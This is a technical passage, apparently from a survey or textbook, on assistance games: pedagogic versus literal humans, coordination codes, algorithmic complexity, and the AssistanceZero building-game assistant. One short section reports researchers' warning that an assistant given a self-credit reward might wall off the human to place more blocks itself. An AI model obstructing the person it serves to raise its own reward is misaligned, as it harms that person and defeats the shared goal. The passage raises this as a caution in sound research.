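For example, suppose there are two good spots with weights 1 and 0.8, and the robot would expect feature totals of 5 and 4. Staying at the better spot gives totals of 10 and 0, for a reward of 10. Visiting both gives 5 and 3, for a reward of 7.4. With η = 0.1, the first path scores 10 − 0.1 × 41 = 5.9 and the second scores 7.4 − 0.1 × 1 = 7.3, so she visits both.

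The experiment used 500 randomly drawn values of θ, with 3 features and again with 10. It measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot's chosen policy earns than the best policy. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages in the thesis.

| | Regret, 3 features | Regret, 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstration | 11.3 | 16.1 |
| Instructive demonstration | 0.2 | 4.3 |

Instructive demonstrations also did better on two measures of how close the inferred reward was to the true one (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for all three measures). With 10 features, though, the error in the robot's estimate of the rewards fell only from 15.3 to 13.3, while its regret fell by almost three quarters.

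Regret also depended on how rational the robot expected the human to be, and was lowest when the robot expected moderate noise in her behaviour. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from her actions, as with β = 0 in the kitchen example. A robot that expects perfect behaviour expects the same path for many values of θ, so the human cannot show it which of those values is hers.

The simulated human knew exactly how the robot would interpret her path, but real teachers have to guess. These figures are therefore better read as a measure of what good teaching could achieve than as a forecast of how well people will teach.

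### Pragmatic assistants

The assistant can draw stronger conclusions from the human's actions if she is teaching. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) calls a human *pedagogic* if she takes into account what the assistant will learn from her actions. An assistant is *pragmatic* if it interprets her actions assuming that she does this, much as a listener considers why a speaker chose certain words.

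In their cooking example, the human wants soup but the assistant thinks she wants salad. Salad needs chopped spinach, and soup has none. At her second turn, the human waits. A *literal* assistant assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe, so it doesn't infer that she wants soup. A pragmatic assistant reasons that she would have added spinach to make her goal clear if she wanted salad, so she must want soup. She acts the same way with both assistants, but only the pragmatic one helps her finish the dish.

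This reasoning could go on forever, with the human thinking about the assistant's belief, the assistant thinking about what she thinks of its belief, and so on. Fisac and colleagues stop the regress by looking for two rules that are consistent with each other, one for how the human chooses her actions and one for how the assistant updates its belief. The human is Boltzmann-rational, but the value Q of each of her actions now also depends on the assistant's current belief and on the assistant's action, which she sees first. Q includes the benefit of changing that belief, since a better-informed assistant helps more later. Her choices therefore depend on how the assistant updates its belief, which it does using her choice probabilities. An algorithm can find a consistent pair of rules by working backwards from the last step.

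With four recipes, all equally likely at the start, the simulated pairs cooked the right one this often:

| Human's rationality | Expert human, literal assistant | Pedagogic human, pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Both the human and the robot behave differently between the two columns, so comparing them doesn't show which change matters more. A later experiment in Hadfield-Menell's thesis varied the human's behaviour separately, and its results show that much of the benefit depends on her. When the human taught, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time, even if her choices were noisy. When she acted as if alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she was not.

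### When the two sides use different codes

Fisac and colleagues' solution need not be unique. Suppose the human presses a blue or a red button to tell the assistant whether to pick up a blue object or a red one. Matching the colours works, but so does the opposite code, provided the human and the assistant both use it. If only one of them does, the assistant always picks up the wrong object.

The code in the paperclips example can also be reversed, so that the assistant responds to two paperclips with 90 staples and to two staples with 90 paperclips. A human with θ = 0.2 should then make two paperclips, for a total of 2 × 0.2 + 90 × 0.8 = 72.4. Neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. The average total is 68.3, only 1 less than with the natural code. But if this human uses the natural code while the assistant uses the reversed one, she makes two staples, the assistant makes 90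 paperclips, and the total is 19.6.

Codes can also be completely arbitrary. Hadfield-Menell describes a demonstration on a map without lava, where the human has two equally good routes. She can use her choice of route to tell the assistant whether she likes lava, which it will encounter later, and either route could mean yes. If she chooses at random and the assistant ignores her choice, neither can improve the outcome by changing strategy alone, although both would do better with a code.

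The definition of an assistance game doesn't cover how the players come to share a code. The optimal policy pair is the best they could do if they agreed on everything before the human saw θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the question of how to reach that agreement to later work. People often settle on the option that stands out, such as matching the colours, and Fisac and colleagues think assistants will need to take this into account. Agreeing on a code is also easier if the human's actions have consequences besides informing the assistant. In the paperclips example, the reversed code makes the human produce items she doesn't want, which gives both players a small reason to prefer the natural one.

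### Should the assistant assume that the human is teaching?

A designer who doesn't know whether people will teach has to risk one of two mistakes. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask which is worse.

In their illustration, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human, who isn't trying to teach, walks on it half the time, while a pedagogic human always walks on it to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both use the pavement. If both cases are equally likely and the robot sees the human use the pavement, a literal robot concludes that the grass has a 1/3 chance of being allowed, while a pragmatic robot is certain that it is forbidden.

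To compare the mistakes, let a right decision about the grass be worth 1 and a wrong one −1, and let asking reduce the reward by 0.1, as in the kitchen. After seeing the human on the pavement, the literal robot asks and the pragmatic one doesn't. Their average rewards are:

| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.925 | 0.95 |
| Pragmatic robot | 0.5 | 1 |

Treating a teacher as literal loses 0.05, and treating a literal human as a teacher loses 0.425. Milli and Dragan prove that in every game with a shared payoff, a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal human. The proof compares three neighbouring pairs:

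1. With a pedagogic human, the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because it is the best response to her.
2. With a literal robot, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal one, because she has adapted to that robot. She only has to improve on literal behaviour, so she can still make mistakes.
3. With a literal human, the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one, because it is the best response to her.

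The result follows from the second and third steps together. A literal robot isn't always the better choice, though, because by the first step, the pragmatic robot does better when people teach. With the numbers above, the pragmatic robot is better if more than 89% of people teach.

Milli and Dragan tested this on data from an earlier study of human teaching, *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), whose model predicts that teachers will sometimes take routes that would be inefficient for someone just doing the task. Sixty people recruited online moved through grids towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, giving eight possible reward functions. Some participants scored only for their own moves. Others were told that another person would see their demonstration and that this learner's points would count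 towards their bonus. The second group visited more of the safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles.

Milli and Dragan gave these demonstrations to both kinds of robot and counted how often each guessed the right reward function. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot when both learned from people who were trying to teach, but that difference wasn't significant. The pragmatic robot had done better than the literal one with simulated teachers who followed the pragmatic robot's model exactly.

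One reason is that people differ. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed group, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one, so people must also depart from the pedagogic model in other ways that lower its accuracy more.

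Giving the pragmatic robot a model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour didn't help, although this model predicted people's actions much better. Milli and Dragan show how a model can predict actions better but infer θ worse. Suppose three guests want tea and six want coffee. One tea drinker and two coffee drinkers hesitate, and the rest reach for the right tin. In an accurate model, a third of each group hesitates. With a prior of 0.5 that a guest wants coffee, this model gives a probability of 0.5 that a hesitating guest wants coffee. A worse model, in which two thirds of coffee drinkers and a third of tea drinkers hesitate, gives 0.67, which is the true share. The error in the model here offsets an error in the prior, and with the right prior the accurate model would give the better estimate. This is a further reason to check the inferred θ as well as the predictions.

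The evidence from real people comes from one small task, in which they thought they were teaching a person. It still favours the literal assistant as a default, since the pragmatic one showed no advantage even with people who were trying to teach. Milli and Dragan suggest working on making assistants easier to teach, and think simpler ones may be better for this. The paperclips example already uses a simple assistant. It assumes the human is an expert and wrongly concludes from her making one of each that θ is exactly 0.5, but it still makes the batch she wants.

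## Computing the best pair of policies

In the paperclips example, a few lines of arithmetic were enough to work out how the human should teach. Larger games need an algorithm that searches for the human's and the assistant's policies together, because how good each policy is depends on the other. This search is intractable for cooperating players in general. It is still hard in assistance games, but easier than in the general case because only one player has private information.

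### Why two players are harder than one

Assistance games are a kind of decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, a problem in which several players share a reward but observe different things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a proof from 2000 that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, which means they are as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. General algorithms for them take doubly exponential time, so the exponent grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

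The double exponential comes from the number of possible policies. Suppose a player acts ten times and makes one of two observations between actions. She can face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different histories. If she can choose between two actions after each history, she has 2¹⁰²³ possible policies, or about 10³⁰⁸.

A single player in a POMDP can replace the history with a belief. This is harder for two players who have seen different things, because the first player's best action depends on what the second has seen and on what the second thinks the first has seen.

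### An imagined coordinator

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this difficulty with a method that Ashutosh Nayyar and colleagues published in 2013. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see, and who tells each player how to use their private information. In an assistance game, each step then goes as follows:

1. The coordinator knows the state and all past actions. It doesn't know θ, but it has a belief about it.
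2. It chooses an action for the assistant. For the human, it chooses a rule that names an action for each possible θ.
3. The human looks up her own θ in the rule and takes the action named there.
4. The coordinator sees her action and updates its belief. Any θ for which the rule named a different action now has probability zero.

In the kitchen, suppose the human's only actions are to reach for the tea tin or the coffee tin. The coordinator can give her one of four rules: reach for the tin she wants, reach for the tin she doesn't want, always reach for the tea, or always reach for the coffee. If she reaches for the tea, the coordinator's belief that she wants tea rises from 0.5 to 1 under the first rule, falls to 0 under the second, and stays at 0.5 under the third.

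The coordinator is a single player who can't see θ, so it faces an ordinary POMDP. The hidden state is a pair, a world state and a value of θ, which gives |S| × |Θ| possibilities. The original drinks example has four states and two drinks, so there are 8. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state also has to include everything each player has privately observed. After each player has made ten private binary observations, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of observations alone. The reduction therefore changes if the human sees anything besides θ that the assistant can't.

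Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward. The players can also carry out any of the coordinator's policies without its help, because both see everything it sees. Solving the coordinator's POMDP therefore gives an optimal pair of policies.

It also shows that the players don't need to remember the whole history. The coordinator needs only its belief, which is the same as the assistant's because they see the same things. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's actions depend only on the current state and its belief, and the human's depend only on those and θ. For example, if the assistant is certain that the human wants tea, its policy doesn't need to take into account whether she said so or reached for the tin.

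Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the calculation assumes a designer can program both players, which is infeasible when one is a person. They suggest that the result could still help train people to be better teachers.

The reduced problem still takes a lot of computation to solve, because at every step the coordinator has to choose among all possible rules that assign the human an action for each value of θ. If the human has 5 actions and θ has 10 possible values, there are 5¹⁰ rules, or about 9.8 million. If the assistant also has 5 actions, the coordinator has about 49 million combinations of a rule and an assistant action to choose from. With 20 values of θ, there are about 95 trillion rules, even before counting the assistant's actions.

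### Choosing the human's action separately for each θ

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) shows that an algorithm doesn't have to go through these rules. Standard methods for POMDPs work backwards from the last step, using a Bellman update to calculate the value of acting now from the values one step later. They build up *conditional plans*, which specify the assistant's next action and how it will continue after each possible human action.

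Once a plan is fixed, the assistant's response to every human action is fixed too. What a coffee drinker would do then has no effect on what a tea drinker earns. The algorithm can therefore find the best action for each θ separately, using

value of the plan for θ = reward now + γ × max over aᴴ of the average value of the plan's continuation after aᴴ.

Suppose the human reaches for a tin and the assistant then makes a drink. The right drink is worth +1 and the wrong one −1, and reaching for the tin she doesn't want subtracts 0.1. The assistant has four plans.

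| Assistant's plan | Tea drinker's best reach and value | Coffee drinker's best reach and value | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| make the drink she reaches for | tea, 1 | coffee, 1 | 1 |
| make the other drink | coffee, 0.9 | tea, 0.9 | 0.9 |
| always make tea | tea, 1 | coffee, −1 | 0 |
| always make coffee | tea, −1 | coffee, 1 | 0 |

The algorithm uses the assistant's belief only in the last column, where it compares the plans. It saves no work in this small example, because two drinkers with two possible reaches each require four calculations per plan, and there are only four rules. But with 5 actions and 10 values of θ, the algorithm needs 50 calculations per plan instead of having to consider 9.8 million rules. Malik and colleagues prove that the modified update still finds an optimal policy.

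The test used a cooking game in which a human and an assistant prepare ingredients for a recipe that only the human knows. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, since they can prepare either ingredient or do nothing. The table shows how long an exact algorithm took to find the assistant's best policy.

| Recipes | Rules for the human | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
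| 2 | 9 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 27 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 81 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | 729 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. Extra ingredients slowed both updates more than extra recipes did, probably because a plan needs a separate continuation for each human action, so the number of plans still grows quickly with the number of actions. With three ingredients, the modified update took five seconds, and the standard one hadn't finished after two hours.

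Larger games need approximate algorithms, and the modified update improves these too. One such algorithm calculates values only at a sample of beliefs. Given an hour on a game with five ingredients, the standard version found a policy worth 0, while the modified version reached the maximum of 0.9025, and did so again with six and seven ingredients. Malik and colleagues prove a limit on the error of this algorithm:

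error ≤ (highest reward − lowest reward) × ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest distance from any belief that can arise to the nearest belief in the sample. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, an ε of 0.001 limits the error to 0.1. An ε of 0.01 limits it only to 1, so the guarantee requires a very dense sample.

A second approximate algorithm estimates values by simulating many random games. With four ingredients and four recipes, it reached an average value of 0.63 using the modified update and 0.43 using the standard one, though both varied widely.

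### What the update assumes about the human

The modified update requires the human to know θ and see the whole state. Its basic form also assumes that she always takes the best action. Malik and colleagues relax this last assumption by replacing the maximum with an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. These probabilities may be any known function of her Q-values, so she could be Boltzmann-rational, for example, or usually take the best action but sometimes pick at random.

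The best plan can depend on the human model. If the human in the example above is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she sometimes reaches for the wrong tin, and making whatever she reaches for is worth 0.77. Always making tea is then better if the assistant initially believes she wants tea with probability above 0.91, whereas it is never better with a perfectly rational human.

Her Q-values depend on the assistant's future responses, so the update assumes that she can predict them well. This assumption doesn't hold for someone who misunderstands the assistant or is still learning what she wants.

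Malik and colleagues tested the resulting policies in a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. One robot followed the computed optimal policy, and the other assumed that the human acted as an expert working alone. With five recipes, people succeeded significantly more often with the first robot, but with two, three or four recipes there was little difference. Averaged over all tasks, the first robot's advantage was not quite significant (p = 0.08). Ten of the 12 people said they preferred the first robot.

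The experimenters had told the participants which robot was designed on the assumption that they would teach it, and ten of the participants had a technical background. Each task lasted only two steps. The study suggests that people can carry out the human's policy in an optimal pair when someone explains the assistant to them and the game is short. It doesn't show that they would do so unprompted, and the experiment on teaching with coloured tiles gives some reason for doubt.

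### The assistant's own problem is still hard

The modified update removes the computation needed to choose the human's rule, but the assistant still has to plan under uncertainty. Fern and colleagues prove that finding the assistant's best policy in a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete, even when the human's policy is fixed and known. This means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in the worst case.

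The result holds even if every action has a deterministic effect on the world. POMDPs with deterministic effects are in general easier (only NP-complete), but in a hidden-goal MDP the human's random choices can supply the randomness that the effects lack.

The proof turns a known hard problem about logical formulas into an assistance problem. Consider two conditions on x and y, each of which can be true or false:

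- at least one of x and y is true;
- at least one of x and y is false.

The human's hidden goal is one of these conditions. She sets x at random, the assistant then sets y, and they earn 1 if her condition holds. Her choice of x reveals nothing about her goal, so the assistant can guarantee the reward only by satisfying both conditions, which it does by setting y to the opposite of x. With many variables set in turn, deciding whether the assistant can always succeed is PSPACE-complete, because it means deciding whether a long formula of this kind is true.

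Fern and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are "quite pathological", because the human's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. They therefore study a more restricted problem, the *helper-action MDP*. At each step, the assistant offers help with one action, such as opening a door or suggesting a shortcut to a folder. If that action suits the human's goal, she takes it and they earn a reward of 1. Otherwise she carries on as she would have done and loses nothing.

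Even this problem is PSPACE-complete if the environment is random. It becomes easy if the human has only one acceptable action in each situation for each goal, because the assistant can then earn the highest possible average reward by following a simple rule. The assistant lists the goals that fit what the human has done so far. For each action, it adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals for which that action is acceptable, and it offers the action with the largest total. Fern and colleagues call the rule myopic because it never looks ahead.

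They also prove that the rule does well when she has several acceptable actions. Every time she declines an offer, the total prior probability of the goals left on the list falls by at least half:

1. If the offered action suited goals with at least half of the remaining probability, her refusal rules all of them out.
2. If it suited goals with less than half, the same is true of every other action, since the rule offers the action with the most. The action she takes instead then leaves only the goals that it suits.

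After n refusals, at most 2⁻ⁿ of the original probability is left, and this still includes the prior probability of her true goal. If she wants one of 1,000 equally likely folders, she can refuse at most 9 offers, because a tenth refusal would leave less than 1/1,000. The average number of refusals is at most the entropy of the prior, which measures in bits how uncertain the assistant is at the start. If she wants one particular folder half the time and each of the other 999 equally often, the average is below 6. No method could do much better than this in every case, because in some problems with 1,000 goals any assistant averages about 5 refusals.

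In the general hidden-goal problem, a wrong action can do harm, and the simple rule has no such guarantee. Fern and colleagues instead calculate the value each action would have if the assistant were about to learn the goal, averaged over its current belief about the goal. They tested approximations of this method with 12 graduate students, who had to open doors to move around a grid. The assistants cut the number of doors the students had to open by more than half. An assistant that opened doors at random would have cut it by 25%, and one that knew each goal would have cut it by 78%.

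This shortcut assigns no value to gaining information, which can be a serious fault. In the original drinks example with γ = 1, it assigns a value of 0 to serving immediately, 0.9 to asking and 1 to waiting, because it assumes that the assistant will know the right drink at the next step. The human speaks only when asked, so the assistant waits forever. Fern and colleagues didn't include questions in their experiments but expect that a small amount of looking ahead would handle them. In this example, looking ahead would help only if delay reduced the reward. Otherwise, waiting keeps its value of 1 however many steps the assistant looks ahead.

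### A new θ every round

The algorithms above require a prior and a human model. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, studies whether a human and an assistant can learn to play well together without being given either. In its *online assistance game*, the two play many rounds, and θ may change from round to round. In each round, the human sees θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and then both see the reward, which is between 0 and 1.

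Seeing the reward helps the assistant less than it would in the original game, where θ stays fixed. The assistant also learns from the reward only how good its own response was, while the human knows θ and can work out what every other response would have earned.

The paper measures failure by *assistance regret*. For a number α between 0 and 1, this is

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward the players earned).

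Suppose the best fixed pair would have earned 90 over 100 rounds and the players earned 70. With α = 1, the regret is 90 − 70 = 20. With α = 0.632, the players are compared with 0.632 × 90 ≈ 56.9, so the regret is −13.1. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, in the long run the players earn on average at least α times as much as the best fixed pair.

### Choosing the trays

The best pair of policies is hard to find because there are so many pairs. With 10 values of θ and 5 actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion. Like Malik and colleagues, the paper first uses the fact that once the assistant's policy is fixed, the human can pick the best action separately for each θ. This leaves only 5⁵ = 3,125 assistant policies to compare, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of human actions.

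The next step uses a property called *submodularity*, which means diminishing returns. For example, suppose the human wakes up each morning wanting one of six drinks, all equally often. She has two buttons, and the assistant answers each button with one of three trays:

- tray 1 has tea, coffee, cocoa and milk;
- tray 2 has tea, coffee and juice;
- tray 3 has cocoa, milk and water.

The reward is 1 if the tray has the drink she wants, and she presses whichever button brings it. Assigning tray 2 to the first button satisfies her on three mornings in six. If the first button already brings tray 1, assigning tray 2 to the second button adds only the one morning in six when she wants juice. Returns diminish in this way in every online assistance game, because each new response the human can call on adds less when she already has good ones.

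Algorithms that exploit diminishing returns may miss the best answer. An algorithm that picks the best single tray first chooses tray 1, and can then satisfy her on only five mornings in six, although trays 2 and 3 together would satisfy her every time. The paper's algorithm first divides each button among the trays in fractions, which makes the choice a smooth problem that is easier to solve. It then picks one tray per button at random, based on those fractions. On average, this random step keeps at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the fractional solution's value.

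Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best reward in general. The proof uses games like the one with the trays. In 1998 Uriel Feige showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases in which some choice of k sets covers every item from cases in which no choice of k sets covers much more than 63% of them. If players could efficiently learn to earn more than 63% of the best reward, one could tell which case holds from how much they earn in the matching game. This would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The result concerns games with many actions, but with three trays and two buttons one can try all nine policies.

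### Learning at the same time

The players also have to agree on what each of the human's actions means while both are still learning. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the human runs an algorithm that chooses policies for both players, and she follows her own. The assistant learns from the rewards which response works best for each of her actions. It has to relearn whenever her algorithm changes the policies, so the paper uses an algorithm that changes them only about √T times. With k changes, the assistant's regret grows like √(T × k). Setting k = √T gives √(T × √T) = T^(3/4).

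If the players can agree on a code before the game, the regret grows only like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better than √T. When the human's algorithm changes its policies, she plays a secret sequence of actions that announces the change, then spells out the assistant's new policy. With 5 actions each and 10,000 rounds, the announcement takes 12 rounds and the policy takes 5. The chance that she ever plays the secret sequence by accident is at most 1 in 10,000.

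These bounds are informative only for very long games. If each player has 5 actions and the unstated constants in the bounds are 1, the T^(3/4) bound is larger than the total reward available until the game has lasted more than 200 billion rounds. For the √T bound, the threshold is about 80 million rounds. Real performance could be much better, and the paper notes that the bounds may depend too heavily on the number of actions.

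The guarantees also require that the sequence of θs, which may be arbitrary, is fixed before play starts. Suppose instead that an adversary picks the drink each morning after seeing all earlier play, and there are three drinks but only two buttons. If the assistant is likely to serve tea and coffee correctly, each of them needs its own button, so it will probably get cocoa wrong. The adversary can always find a drink that the assistant serves correctly at most half the time. In hindsight, a fixed pair of policies that handled the two most frequent drinks would have been right at least two thirds of the time. So the players lose at least 1/6 per round compared with that pair, however long they play.

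That loss is measured against the full reward of the best fixed pair. Against the weaker target of 63% of that reward, the same argument gives a loss only if the human has at least four actions. With either target, the paper's guarantees don't apply to a person whose wishes depend on what the assistant did earlier.

Each player also acts only once per round, and only what the players have learned carries over to the next round. The guarantees therefore don't cover tasks like baking a pie or building a house, where θ stays the same and early actions limit later ones. The paper leaves this case open, along with games in which the assistant also has private information. For long tasks with many possible goals, designers currently rely on neural networks, which lack these guarantees.

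The human's side of the algorithm may be the hardest part to use in practice. She would have to keep track of every past θ, repeatedly solve an optimisation problem over all pairs of actions, and follow the resulting policy even where another action looked better to her. A program could do this, but people don't make everyday choices, such as what to drink in the morning, this way. The assistant's side is more practical, since it requires only the assistant's actions, the human's actions and the reward. But the guarantee applies only to the two algorithms together, so it doesn't cover how well this assistant would do with a person who acts in her own way.

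## Training assistants on large problems

The exact methods described above work through the values of θ one at a time, which is possible for six recipes but not for every house someone might want to build. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to help in a building game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier work on assistance games had considered fewer than 20. With the human's policy fixed, the assistant's problem is still an assistance POMDP, but the network only approximates the best response.

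### The building game

The game is a simplified Minecraft. Two players move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. The parameter θ is a complete grid containing a finished house, drawn from a collection of houses that people built for an earlier project. The human sees the house as a transparent blueprint. The assistant sees only the blocks in place and what the human does, and the two can't talk. Each player can wait, move, place a block or break one, which gives over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment.

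The reward for each step is the decrease in the number of blocks the players still have to place or break to finish the house. If the human places a correct block while the assistant puts one where the blueprint has air, the step earns 1 − 1 = 0. As before, the assistant can't see the reward while playing.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning did almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. PPO plays many games and makes an action more likely if it was followed by more reward than expected. A program that imitated recorded players stood in for the human. Alone, this program completed 70.8% of a house on average and placed or broke 200 blocks. With the PPO assistant, it completed 71.6% and placed or broke 203 blocks, and the assistant's share of the house was 0.0%.

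PPO could build a house when it could see the goal, so the difficulty came from the goal being hidden. Early in training, the assistant knows nothing about houses, and most of the blocks it places are wrong. If one block in ten is right, placing a block earns −0.8 on average, while waiting earns 0. The assistant therefore most easily learns to stop placing blocks, and once it stops, it gets no more practice at placing them well.

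The shared score adds noise. Suppose the human has a 50% chance of placing a correct block at each step. With γ at 0.95, as in these experiments, her part of the discounted total has a standard deviation of 1.6, which easily hides the 1 point that a correct block from the assistant would add.

To reduce the noise, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. This raised its share of the house to 7.2% when combined with a network without memory and an extra training signal for choosing the right block type. But they warn that the new reward "no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous", because the assistant may gain by keeping the human from acting. Suppose ten blocks are missing and each player would place five. If the assistant walls the human off and places all ten, its reward rises from 5 to 10. The shared reward would still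 be at most 10, and the house would take longer to finish.

### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with *tree search*, which simulates sequences of moves before choosing one. Tree search requires a way to determine what follows each move and what reward it brings. The rules of chess determine both. But in the building game, the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on a house that the assistant can't see.

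AssistanceZero therefore uses a recurrent network, one with a memory of the game so far, that has four outputs:

- probabilities for the assistant's next action;
- the value, meaning the discounted reward it expects from here on;
- the goal, as a probability for each block type at each location of the finished house;
- probabilities for the human's next action.

The third output makes the number of goals manageable. A full belief would need a probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, but the network produces only 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 numbers. These numbers can't represent connections between locations, such as both sides of a roof being made of the same material. This doesn't matter for the immediate reward, which is a sum over locations. The network also predicts again after every action, so seeing the human build one side in brick can change its prediction for the other.

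Each simulated line of play goes as follows:

1. The search picks an assistant action to try. It favours actions that have done well in earlier simulations, that the first output considers likely, and that it has seldom tried.
2. It draws a human action from the fourth output.
3. It works out the next state from the rules of the game and estimates the reward from the goal output. If that output gives brick a probability of 0.7 at some location, placing brick there counts as 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
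4. It continues until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined yet. The value output then stands in for the rest of the game, and the search updates the average value of each action along the way.

After 100 simulations, the assistant chooses an action, favouring those the search tried most often. The search estimates the human's share of the reward using the goal prediction made after her simulated action, because that action is evidence about the house she wants.

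Training alternates between playing games with this search and adjusting the network to reduce five losses.

| What the loss compares | Purpose |
|---|---|
| action output and the search's choice | later searches start from better suggestions |
| value output and the reward that followed | the search can stop after a few steps |
| goal output and the true house | the network learns to infer the goal |
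| goal output and its own earlier predictions | the network doesn't fit the latest houses too closely |
| human-action output and what the human did | the network learns to anticipate her |

The third loss gives the network a clear training signal for every location, even in games where the assistant did nothing, because the training program chose the house and can supply the correct answer. Prediction alone wasn't enough, since Laidlaw and colleagues also gave PPO a goal-prediction loss and it didn't improve their best version of PPO. In AssistanceZero, the search uses the prediction to work out which blocks are worth placing.

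With the same imitating human as before, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, and the human's block actions fell from 200 to 158. The share of the house that the pair completed rose from 70.8% to 79.8%. None of these houses had been used in training. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly, the results were as good, so the search helps mainly during training. In separate tests, removing the network's memory reduced the assistant's share from 25% to about zero, and removing the fourth loss reduced it to 18%.

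### Eight models of the human

An assistant trained this way is limited by the quality of its human model. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half they had help from an experienced player who couldn't see the blueprint. The researchers then compared eight human models.

Two of the models learned to maximise the reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three imitated the recorded people, using the solo sessions, the assisted sessions or both. The last three used piKL, a tree search for reward that starts from the imitation model's suggestions, so that it plans ahead while staying close to what people do. For imitation and piKL, the table shows the models that used all the sessions. The log loss, used earlier to score beliefs about θ, here measures how well each model predicted the next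 actions of people building alone (lower is better).

| Human model | Log loss | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| the people themselves | – | 80% |

The PPO model, which approximates a Boltzmann-rational human, predicted people very badly. Its log loss was 12.23, whereas spreading probability evenly over 20,000 actions would give 9.9. A noisier version might have predicted better, but it would also have built more slowly.

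The imitation model predicted single actions best, but in ten minutes it built only half as much as people did. Its small errors add up and lead it into situations that never came up in the recordings. Adding planning fixed most of this with little loss of accuracy. The planning model matches people's speed partly because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned how closely it follows the imitation model. With a looser setting it built 82% of the house in ten minutes, and with a tighter one it built 65%.

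They also trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested it with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the two reward maximisers did worst, so they chose the piKL model that used all the recordings. On its own, this model completed 90% of a house with 245 block actions. With AssistanceZero's help, it took 179 actions, and the assistant built 26% of the house.

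Two other assistants barely helped this simulated human. The first, similar to an autocomplete tool, predicted what the human would do next and acted when it was confident. It built 2.3% of the house. The second started from the same network, then learned to imitate the experienced player, and built 2.9%. It had only nine sessions to imitate, so its result is better evidence about imitation with few demonstrations than with many.

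### Tests with people

After a practice round, sixteen people then built a house four times, in varying order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

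This is good evidence that an assistant can learn to infer a very complex goal from what a person does, but the sample is small and the task fits the assistance-game model unusually well. The experimenters gave each participant a blueprint, so every human knew θ exactly and had no reason to change it. Once the house was known, the reward was easy to write, because a program can count blocks. But people who ask for help with an essay rarely have a finished version that a program could compare with the draft.

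The study also has no full RLHF baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual comparisons of single responses would make little sense in this game, because more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements and nobody can say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. That is a fair reason to leave out the baseline, but without it the experiment can't show that assistance games beat RLHF.

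### Training both players together

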